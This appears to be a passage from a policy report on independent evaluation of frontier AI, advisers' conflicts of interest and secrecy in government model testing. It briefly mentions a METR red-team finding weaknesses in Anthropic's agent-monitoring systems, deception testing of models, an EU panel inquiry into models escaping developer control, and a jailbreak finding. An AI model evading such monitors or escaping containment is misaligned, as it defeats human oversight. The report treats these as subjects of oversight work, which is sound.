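| Internal data | Private reports, test results and other records that the company provides | Records the company doesn't provide |
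| Staff-like access | Internal tools and documents, and employees who can answer questions | Anything the company also keeps from most of its staff |

Outsiders can find many faults by using the publicly available product, and they don't need anyone's approval to publish what they find. But the company can change the product at any time.

Pre-release testing gives outsiders an earlier and often clearer view of a model. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. But even a thorough test reveals little about the company. An evaluator with one copy of the model and a set of tasks probably won't find out if engineers are using ten thousand copies to design its successor.

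Evaluators need a company's internal data to study the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider using the public product could hardly have made that judgment, because it depended on how work inside Anthropic was changing.

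A company that chooses which documents an evaluator sees can still leave out an important one, by mistake or on purpose. Giving evaluators the same kind of access as staff reduces this problem, because an evaluator who hears about an odd result can look it up, ask the engineer who found it and request the original data. Brief access can also be useful. Before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

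### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

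Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would instead examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The company compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't remove them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

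METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require redactions. The headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) said that the company would be unable to silence its evaluators. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

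Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would also help its rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

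METR learns far more from the arrangement than the public does. This is still better than having only Anthropic's account, and METR used its access to disagree with the company about the early warning threshold. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis without the same data.

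### OpenAI's four assessors

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive people, Transluce builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies the computations inside them. The organizations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

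Using four organizations makes it less likely that a single group's blind spot will affect every assessment. But an agreed scope can stop an assessor from pursuing evidence that leads to another part of the company. If Apollo found signs of deception that seemed to come from a training method outside its scope, it might have to ask OpenAI for permission to look further. A delay would matter more for a warning about a model due for release next week than for a review of last year's safety procedures.

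METR now works inside both companies. It could notice that one has solved a safety problem that the other still has, although confidentiality may prevent it from sharing the solution. It also knows the secrets of two competitors, which makes it a more attractive target for spies.

### Theft and espionage

Companies have good reason to worry about whom they let in. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's main spy agency would now be looking at "frontier model companies". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that other former officials agreed American counterintelligence hadn't kept up. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, partly blamed agencies' years of putting counterterrorism first.

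Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 someone stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information. It called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

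Admitting a few outside evaluators adds only a little to the risk of a leak at a large company. If 200 employees can see the details of a new training method, admitting six evaluators increases that number by 3%. The risk could rise by more than that if the evaluators take data back to a less secure office, or by less if they use only company computers, as the METR team can. A company can also record what they open and deny them access to the model's trained parameters, which they rarely need to copy.

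A company can also hide an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk, and an outsider who hasn't seen the result can't easily dispute that. Officials could help to separate real security concerns from excuses by setting a common security standard for evaluators. A company would then need a reason other than security to turn away an evaluator who met the standard.

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to build partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include help with "personnel vetting", which could extend to evaluators. Many evaluators might pass a background check without needing a clearance. But the government checks whether someone is likely to betray the country, and developers also worry that an evaluator will soon join a competitor. Defense One notes that the White House has asked agencies to protect American AI but hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence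 system for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research.

### Can company assessors brief governments?

Officials can read whatever an embedded assessor publishes. The assessor's confidentiality agreements with the company determine whether it can privately tell them the rest, and no general US rule gives assessors this right. METR works with UK AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium organized by NIST, but none of these relationships entitles it to pass on Anthropic's confidential information.

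Private briefings are easiest to justify for information that the company redacted to keep it from competitors. A government agency isn't a competitor, and US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. For example, Anthropic could let METR give CAISI an unredacted version of METR's assessment without giving it to OpenAI. Officials would learn more than the public, and could ask METR's staff how confident they were in each piece of evidence.

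Companies might show less to assessors who report to a government. An engineer may admit an embarrassing mistake to a METR researcher working in the same office but not to someone who reports to the NSA. A company might trust one government and not another, or fear that officials would use a safety finding in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic had reason to be cautious after the Commerce Department's June directive led it to take two models offline.

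A narrower agreement could avoid much of this. The company would let assessors tell a named government office about a serious and urgent danger, while ordinary findings would go through the usual review. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as such a danger, and assessors would need protection if they made an honest mistake. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it may not cover someone who works inside a developer but is paid by METR.

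Governments can sometimes demand the information instead. The European Commission can use its powers under the AI Act to request it from the developer, and a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse an American from obeying a valid subpoena. But officials have to know that there is something to ask for, and METR can help them learn where to look because it has the right to say that Anthropic redacted important evidence.

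Even an assessor with a clearance would have trouble using government and company secrets together. Suppose an intelligence report describes a Chinese method for speeding up training, and the assessor has seen Anthropic test something similar. The assessor can't take the report to Anthropic's offices or bring Anthropic's records into a secure government room without permission. Any written comparison would be both classified and commercially confidential, so only cleared officials approved by Anthropic could read it. If METR later wanted to publish part of it, the government and the company could each remove material.

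## How can advisers' conflicts of interest be handled?

Experts who know enough to compare an unreleased model with classified intelligence often have a personal stake in the result. This is a conflict of interest if the stake could distort their advice or could reasonably appear to distort it.

### What can bias an adviser

Conflicts from shares and salary are the easiest to measure. Suppose an agency pays an adviser $16,000 a year, at $800 a day for 20 days. If the adviser also owns $3 million of shares in an AI company, advice that raises the share price by 1% earns the adviser $30,000.

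An adviser who owns no shares in an AI company may still depend on one. A professor's laboratory may rely on a company's grants or free computing time, and an evaluator can't test unreleased models without the company's permission. The company rarely needs to threaten them, because they already know what it could withdraw. Assessors embedded in AI companies are in the same position.

Hopes of a future job are harder to detect. A young researcher who advises the NSA this year may want to join Google DeepMind next year, but has nothing to declare until they start discussing a job with the company.

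Even advisers with no ties to any company can be biased by loyalty to the agency that sponsors them, since they may want to be invited back. Employees face more of this pressure than outsiders, which is why CAISI's informal reporting to the White House raised the concerns about independence that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes.

Some advisers have publicly committed to a view on AI risk. Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI down would cost lives. In September 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI and crypto czar, said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Yoshua Bengio has warned since 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. All three would be embarrassed to give advice that contradicted these statements. But a strong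 opinion is weak evidence of bias, because a scientist may have reached it by studying the subject. A panel of people who had never expressed a view on AI risk would contain few experts on it.

### Why the best-informed people have the most conflicts

Most people who know how to train a frontier model learned at the few companies that can afford it, and many own shares as a result. Researchers elsewhere often need these companies' models or money. The best people in the field therefore tend to have some link to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to look for weaknesses in a model, as Zenner notes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025).

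An expert can leave a company and sell their shares, but their knowledge may be out of date if they then wait two years before advising a government. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 100-fold in that time.

Conflicts of interest are less severe for some subjects. A cryptographer can judge an attack on encryption without having trained a model, and a university biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Agencies have to tolerate serious conflicts mainly when they ask how companies build the newest models or what the next ones will be able to do.

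### What American law requires

An agency can appoint an outside expert as a special government employee if it expects the expert to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. An adviser who attends a few meetings a year will stay well below that limit, but a specialist who helps during a long emergency could approach it, since 130 days is 26 five-day weeks.

The most important ethics rule for these advisers is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, which applies whether or not the government pays them. They may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own finances, and giving advice counts as taking part. The law also covers the finances of their spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employer, and of any company they are negotiating with for a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years for a willful violation.

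A particular matter is one that focuses on specific companies or people, or on a small, identifiable group of them. Deciding whether one developer's model is dangerous clearly qualifies, and writing rules for all frontier developers probably does too, but advising the president to spend more on science education does not. The matter must also have a real chance of affecting the adviser's finances, though the size of the effect doesn't have to be known.

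Section 208 doesn't cover an adviser's hope of working for a company until job negotiations begin. A separate impartiality rule covers some other ties, such as a job the adviser left within the past year. It applies only when the company is directly involved in the matter, and the agency can let the adviser take part anyway. The rule doesn't require anyone to stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views, so Andreessen's manifesto and Bengio's warnings don't count as conflicts.

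Most special government employees must report their finances to their agency's ethics officials, but the public can't see these reports. Generally, only well-paid advisers who work more than 60 days a year must disclose their finances publicly.

Officials can also grant a written waiver. Usually they must first find that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the adviser's work. For a member of a federal advisory committee, they can instead find that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can ask for a copy of a waiver, but the agency can remove classified information from it. Ethics officials have not yet settled how these rules will work for the Strategic Reserve.

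### An adviser with shares in a rival company

Suppose a computer scientist advises the NSA for ten days a year and owns $400,000 of shares in company A, where she used to work. The agency has tested a new model from a rival, company B, and it scored just below the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director asks her whether the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, and her answer could decide whether the model is designated.

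Designating B's model could help company A. If B gave the government 30 days' access before supplying any other partner, A would have a month with less competition. If that raised A's share price by 0.5%, she would gain $2,000. But the designation could hurt A by advertising B's model as unusually powerful, or by setting a strict precedent for A's next model.

Under section 208, a real possibility of either a gain or a loss is enough to create a conflict, so she doesn't need to know which is more likely. Her lawyer could argue that the effect is too speculative, since the scheme is voluntary and B might ignore it. But she could go to prison if that argument failed, so a cautious ethics official would tell her to treat the effect as a conflict.

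If she recuses herself, she keeps her shares but takes no part in the decision, and her colleagues don't send her the test results. The NSA then loses her knowledge on this question and probably on most later ones, because nearly every designation will involve company A or one of its competitors. She also still knows the classified results she has already seen, some of which might affect the price of her shares.

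Selling the shares would let her answer the question, but it could be expensive. If she paid almost nothing for them and owes the top federal rate of 23.8% on the profit, the tax would be about $95,000. Full-time officials who sell shares to avoid a conflict can often postpone this tax, but special government employees can't. She would also give up any future growth in the shares for a job that takes ten days a year. If A is a private company, it might not let her sell until it next organizes a sale for its shareholders. Even after selling, she might still hope to work at A again.

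With a waiver, she could keep the shares and still advise the NSA. The official granting it would struggle to call $400,000 insignificant unless she was very rich. If she sat on an advisory committee, the official could use the looser test by arguing that the government needed her. The NSA would keep all her expertise, but the conflict would remain, so the director should know about the shares when reading her answer and get a second opinion from someone who doesn't own any.

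Recusal is probably the best choice here, because the NSA has its own testers and can find other people who know how to draw out a model's abilities. A waiver makes more sense for a question that very few people can answer, such as whether a secret Chinese training method could work.

### The President's Council and its report on AI risk

The financial interests on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) are very large. Trump named the first 13 of up to 24 members in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), published on 25 March. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Andreessen. Sacks became co-chair with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Taylor reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026)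 that only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, worked at a university.

All 13 advisers have a financial interest in the growth of AI, according to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026), and the richest five are worth a combined $874 billion. Some of the links are indirect. For example, R&D World notes that Jacob DeWitte runs the nuclear power company Oklo, which has a deal with Meta for data centers.

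On 15 October the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton, agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the council. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last topic could include who pays when a model causes damage, which might well be Meta or Google. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's four leaders, used to be managing partner of Andreessen's investment firm.

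Members of earlier councils served as special government employees. If the current members do too, section 208 would limit their work on this report only if its recommendations focused on a small group of companies, such as frontier developers. Even then, a regulation lets committee members advise on a matter that affects their employer, provided it affects the rest of the industry in the same way. This exemption doesn't cover a member's own shares, so Brin and Zuckerberg would need waivers or would have to stay out of that work. The law might not apply to broad recommendations about the whole economy, although the members could gain or lose far more money from them.

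In 2025, when Sacks was AI and crypto czar, the White House counsel granted him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency policy and one for AI. He and his firm had first sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings. The New York Times later reported that he still had investments in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules. Outsiders could read the government's reasons in the waivers, but they could not easily check whether his remaining investments were small enough to justify the waivers.

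There are reasonable arguments for having people like this on the council. They know what their companies plan to build and can make those companies act on a recommendation. It is public knowledge that Huang sells chips, so the president can allow for that when weighing his advice. The council also has no formal power to make decisions, as R&D World points out. Its members compete with one another, so if Zuckerberg played down a danger in Meta's models, Brin would have a reason to object.

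But competition doesn't remove the interests they share. All of them would gain if the industry grew faster, so none has a financial reason to object if the report understates the risks. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the council was rife with conflicts of interest. Advisers without formal power can also change policy. According to Horizon, Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the June executive order. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, says Andreessen gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political action committee.

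The need for expertise is also a weak justification for this particular group. Taylor notes that earlier councils usually chose companies' chief technology officers or heads of research, who would know much more about training a model than most chief executives. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Under Biden, 19 of the 28 members were academic researchers, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. Brin is a partial exception, since he left retirement in 2023 to work on Google's AI.

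The government therefore accepted very large conflicts of interest without getting much technical knowledge in return. The council could still hear from the executives, but people without a stake in the industry should write its report on AI risk. Some of them could fill its empty seats. In February, before the appointments, Representative Valerie Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to Kratsios and Sacks asking for more transparency about the council.

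### The EU's scientific panel

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise the EU's AI Office, mainly on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their renewable two-year term.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to declare their jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and research funding from the past five years, including money that went to their university. They also had to declare patents, holdings of more than €10,000 in any relevant company, and relatives' interests that could seem to undermine their independence. Unlike American advisers, they had to list roles in which they had defended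 an opinion on the panel's subjects.

A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. If Commission officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or keep them out of particular meetings, drafts and votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations, so a journalist can check, for example, whether Miles Brundage, a member who used to work at OpenAI, has declared any shares in the company.

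Civil society groups and politicians disagreed about how strict the Commission should be about conflicts of interest. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that officials must eliminate conflicts because they can't manage them. It said that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that Europe had enough publicly funded academics to fill the panel. It also warned that companies could get EU decisions overturned in court if the experts who advised on them weren't impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, thought some ties to industry were acceptable if enough panel members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial.

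ICCL has the better argument when the panel's advice could lead to a fine, because a company's lawyers will look for any sign of bias. But its approach would exclude many of the people who have tested frontier models. The Commission's rule is a compromise, and as written it covers only an expert's own job and contracts. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor. He knows a great deal about testing models for deception, but Apollo needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work. The Commission could keep him out of tasks that concern OpenAI.

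Nationality rules may also reduce the panel's expertise. At least 48 of the 60 members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries gets at least one seat if it has a suitable candidate. Zenner doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. Still, the European Commission appointed Bengio, who is Canadian, and Chinese and Egyptian nationals who couldn't normally get an American security clearance.

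The panel has more power than most advisers. If it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, which places further duties on its developer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

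Members can start work on an alert without waiting for officials to ask, unlike the American boards that advised on the hydrogen bomb and interrogation. But an alert needs the support of a majority of all members, or 31 of the panel's 60. If ten members recused themselves, 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%, would have to support it. Recusal therefore has the same effect as voting no, so a strict conflict policy could make it harder to warn about the companies with which the most members have ties.

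To get information from a developer, the member in charge of a task needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members), and the AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the two contributors may see the developer's documents. This protects trade secrets, but the other 57 members may have to vote on an alert without seeing the best evidence.

The AI Act scientific panel hasn't been working long enough to show whether its independence leads to better advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. It then contributed to the questions the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for every case in which a model had broken containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding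 what their first work on cyber risks, weapons and loss of control should cover. The Commission's account doesn't mention any qualified alerts.

The panel also depends on the Commission. Under the AI Act, members may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission appoints them, assigns their tasks, pays for some of their work and decides whether to renew their terms. Companies, meanwhile, might worry about bias against them. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a nonprofit that joined an open letter in November urging EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully, with fines and bans if necessary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the letter. Moës's opinions are public, and the panel's other 59 members can outvote him.

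### Choosing a safeguard

| Conflict | Most useful safeguard | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and salary | Sale of shares, or recusal if the adviser won't sell or still works for the company | Sale discourages recent company researchers from serving; recusal keeps them out of most questions about frontier models |
| Research funding and model access | Public disclosure, and government funding or guaranteed access | Low if governments pay; a ban on company support would exclude many professors and testers |
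| Hope of a future job | A promise not to join an affected company for a fixed period | High among younger researchers, who often have the most recent experience |
| Loyalty to a sponsor | Fixed terms, several sponsors and freedom to choose some questions | Low, though advisers may spend time on questions that officials don't need answered |
| Public positions on AI risk | A mixture of views, with forecasts in writing | Low; excluding outspoken people would remove many specialists in AI risk |

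Disclosure is the least restrictive safeguard because it doesn't directly exclude anyone, but officials have to know how to use the information. They can't calculate how much to discount advice from someone who owns $400,000 of shares, so they may ignore the shares or dismiss a correct warning because of them. Publishing disclosures also deters some experts who value their privacy. Confidential reports protect these experts, but the public then has to trust the ethics officials.

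Governments could do more to secure evaluators' access to models, since an evaluator has less reason to please a company that can't shut them out. The AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their financial and managerial independence from developers, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A low score could warn officials about an evaluator who depends on one developer. But a strict system would penalize the most experienced groups if they gained that experience by working closely with companies.

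Replacing company researchers with staff from FFRDCs would remove most ties to developers but increase dependence on the agencies that fund the centers. Agencies would do better to separate the people who explain the technology from those who write the advice. For example, researchers from three rival companies could answer questions from a panel of five experts who own no AI shares. The researchers would have a reason to correct one another's exaggerations, and the panel would write its conclusions after the researchers left. This would work well for questions about one company's model, but less well for questions about regulation, on which the three companies might agree, or about intelligence too secret to share with them.

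## Who can check assessments and advice that are kept secret?

An adviser with no conflict of interest can still be wrong, and so can the NSA's testers. Scientists normally find each other's mistakes by reading each other's work. If a government classifies the work, only the people it chooses can check it.

### Why officials keep results secret

Publishing a test result can show attackers a weakness. If the NSA published a finding that a model could take over a particular make of pump controller, criminals would learn which controllers to attack and which model to use. Publishing intelligence on foreign laboratories can also expose the people who supplied it. One sentence about a failed training run in Shanghai might let Chinese investigators identify the engineer who had talked to the CIA.

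Companies also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service says those that join the pre-release scheme may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. The answers would be valuable to competitors, and the service warns that federal systems holding them could become a target. In November 2026, Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

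These are good reasons to withhold particular facts, but weaker reasons to withhold the whole framework for pre-release testing. The White House has not classified the framework, according to The Next Web. An official argued, in effect, that an unclassified document need not be public.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and sent back edits, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). This gave companies that the government intends to test a chance to influence rules that their smaller competitors can't read.

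In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of it, but wanted to see its standards, structure and operational details. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

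### What secrecy costs

The June dispute over Anthropic's models shows how hard it is for a company to contest a secret judgment. Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Axios report summarized in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The officials cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. Axios's source said Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government.

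Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had raised the alarm after finding a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. Cybersecurity experts later disputed the warning, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In a letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators said officials had later described their own concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions after 18 days.

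Amazon may still have been right to raise the alarm. But because officials kept the evidence secret, outside experts could challenge it only after customers worldwide had lost access to the models. Showing the evidence to a few experts on the first day might have led to a narrower order or persuaded Anthropic that the order was justified.

Secrecy also lets officials quote advice selectively. The classified estimate of Iraq's weapons recorded the Energy Department's dissent over the aluminum tubes, but the white paper the CIA published in October 2002 attributed the doubts only to "some" specialists. The public could not know that the dissenters were better qualified than the majority.

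### The law on advisory committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to control the many groups of outsiders that advise the government. An agency that sets up an advisory committee must publish the committee's charter, announce its meetings, normally open them to the public, and let people read its papers. The members' points of view must be "fairly balanced", and the agency must guard against improper influence by special interests or by the officials who appointed the members. Courts have disagreed about how far they can enforce the balance rule.

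The act applies to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is writing the report on AI risk for the Super Intelligence Force. The public should therefore be able to watch the council debate its conclusions, although a smaller group of members can prepare the draft in private. The act generally doesn't apply to groups made up entirely of federal officials, to panels that a contractor assembles and manages, or to experts who give their opinions individually. For example, it probably wouldn't apply if an agency phoned ten members of the Strategic Reserve one at a time.

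The act also exempts all the CIA's committees, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee by finding that national security prevents it from complying. A separate law exempts a panel that advises the NSA director on emerging technology and encryption.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Intelligence Advisory Committees Identified*, the director's office once released a report to Congress that listed seven such committees, all exempt. One, the Advanced Technology Board, gave the agencies early notice of scientific developments that might affect them, which is close to what supporters of cleared AI advisers want.

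The office blacked out every member's name. Foreign spies might well target them, but several members had already mentioned their positions in their online biographies. The White House had announced the five members of a group reviewing surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, and the office removed their names too. Without the names, nobody outside government could check whether a member had a financial interest in the advice.

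The exemption is broader than secrecy requires. The ordinary rules already let officials close a meeting to discuss classified information. An exempt committee also escapes the requirement for balanced membership, although balance doesn't make a panel less able to keep secrets. If Jay Clayton sets up an AI panel as Director of National Intelligence, he could exempt it from the open-meeting rules but still voluntarily follow the balance rule and publish the members' names and interests.

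### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the right technical knowledge can catch a mistake.

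Other agencies also combine these jobs. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for new medicines and decides which medicines meet them. But it publishes its standards, explains a rejection to the company, and may have to defend its decision in court. An AI company can't read the NSA's threshold unless officials choose to share it, and the order gives the company no right to sue.

The NSA is also a customer. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute, according to DiMolfetta. Designating a model can give the government up to 30 days' early access to it. The NSA may want the model for its own operations, which could tempt the agency to set the threshold for designation low. It might instead set the threshold high to avoid annoying a supplier. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

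Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the director must consult other senior officials, that several agencies take part in the review, as Axios reported, and that a designation doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing its model. They can also argue that nobody else could do the job as well. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models and handle an encryption crisis. The agency makes a similar case in *Super Intelligence Security Center*, citing its technical expertise and knowledge of threats.

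CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories also test frontier models, but the NSA probably knows the most about hacking. That is a good reason to let it run the test, but not to leave the results unchecked. Consultation is a weak check because none of the officials the director consults can overrule the decision.

### The models that officials reportedly rejected

On 6 December 2026, VandeHei reported that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models was "like a secret regulatory regime". He named no models, companies or dates, and gave no source.

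VandeHei may be counting the models that Anthropic withdrew and OpenAI restricted in June, both publicly known. No official has publicly confirmed that any others were rejected. The NSA's statement two days later answered reports about a pause in encryption research, according to Barrett, so it doesn't settle whether officials rejected models for other reasons.

"Rejected" could also mean several things. The NSA might have refused to install a model on its own networks, as any customer could. It might have asked a company to strengthen a model's safeguards before selling it. Or officials might have told a company not to release a model at all. That would be much more serious, because the June order doesn't authorize a licensing system.

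Officials could get a similar result by making a polite request that mentions export controls. With this possibility in mind, the five senators asked in August what legal authority officials relied on when they requested changes to a model, "formally or informally", with a possible penalty attached, and how they recorded those requests. Without a record, nobody can later check whether a request was legal or sensible.

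There is a reasonable case for discretion. If the government announced a rejection, foreign spies would learn which company had a model worth stealing. A company may also admit a problem sooner if its investors won't immediately read about it. VandeHei finds it unclear why the administration hides this regulation, but he calls the government's cooperation with companies on encryption "smart, proactive thinking".

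These arguments justify hiding names and technical details, but not totals. The United States already publishes how many applications its secret surveillance court receives each year and how many it denies. It could also publish how many models officials tested, how many they designated, and how many they asked companies to hold back. Annual figures would be safer than monthly ones, which might identify a company if it was the only one about to release a model.

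### Ways to check secret work

| Remedy | Who sees what | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors from FFRDCs | Their cleared staff see the model, the secret tasks and the scores | A badly designed or badly run test |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | Everyone sees the rules for early access | Favoritism in choosing partners |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Members and some staff see what agencies give them | Officials exceeding their powers or misreporting advice |
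| Inspectors general | Investigators see internal files and question staff | Broken procedures and claims without evidence |
| Unclassified summaries | Everyone sees the main conclusions | Conclusions that conflict with public evidence |
| Recorded dissent | Everyone who reads the assessment sees who disagreed | A false impression of agreement |
| A second cleared team | The team sees the original evidence | Mistakes in interpreting it |
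| Delayed release | Everyone sees older results | A threshold that was consistently too high or too low |

The Federation of American Scientists proposed the first two remedies in October 2026. The Pentagon would choose qualified FFRDCs to assess the testing standards, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. This would resemble FedRAMP, a federal program in which independent assessors examine a cloud service before agencies approve it. The Federation argues that FFRDCs have no stake in the result because their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

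However, these centers depend on the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) points out. One of the Federation's four examples, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works mainly for the NSA, so it would be a poor choice to check the NSA's work. The other three, at MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, work mainly for the Pentagon. They would have somewhat more freedom to disagree with the NSA, although it is part of the Pentagon.

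A center with a different sponsor would be better. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a new FFRDC to support the Commerce Department, partly by improving methods of evaluating models. The center would not depend on the NSA, but it would take time to build, and Commerce has its own decisions to defend after the June directive.

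The Federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money. The assessor could save time by working alongside the NSA's testers during the 30-day review. The NSA director should have to give written reasons for rejecting the assessor's findings, since the agency could otherwise ignore them.

The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for early access based on what an organization does. A small water company could then show that it supplies a city and ask why a bank got a model first. Critics in Nolan (2026) worry that officials are quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Published criteria would make that harder at little risk to security, because the government could still keep the partners' names secret. But the criteria wouldn't reveal whether the NSA had tested the models properly.

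Congress can see much more, at least in theory. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the agencies, and two appropriations subcommittees control their money. But an article in Just Security about the agencies' own AI projects says the committees receive hundreds of reports and briefings a year, which overwhelm them with detail without helping them understand. It recommends that committee staff specialize in subjects instead of agencies, and that Congress bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts advised Congress on science until 1995. Without such experts, a committee might notice that the NSA had ignored CISA's objection but not that the NSA's testers had given a model too few attempts.

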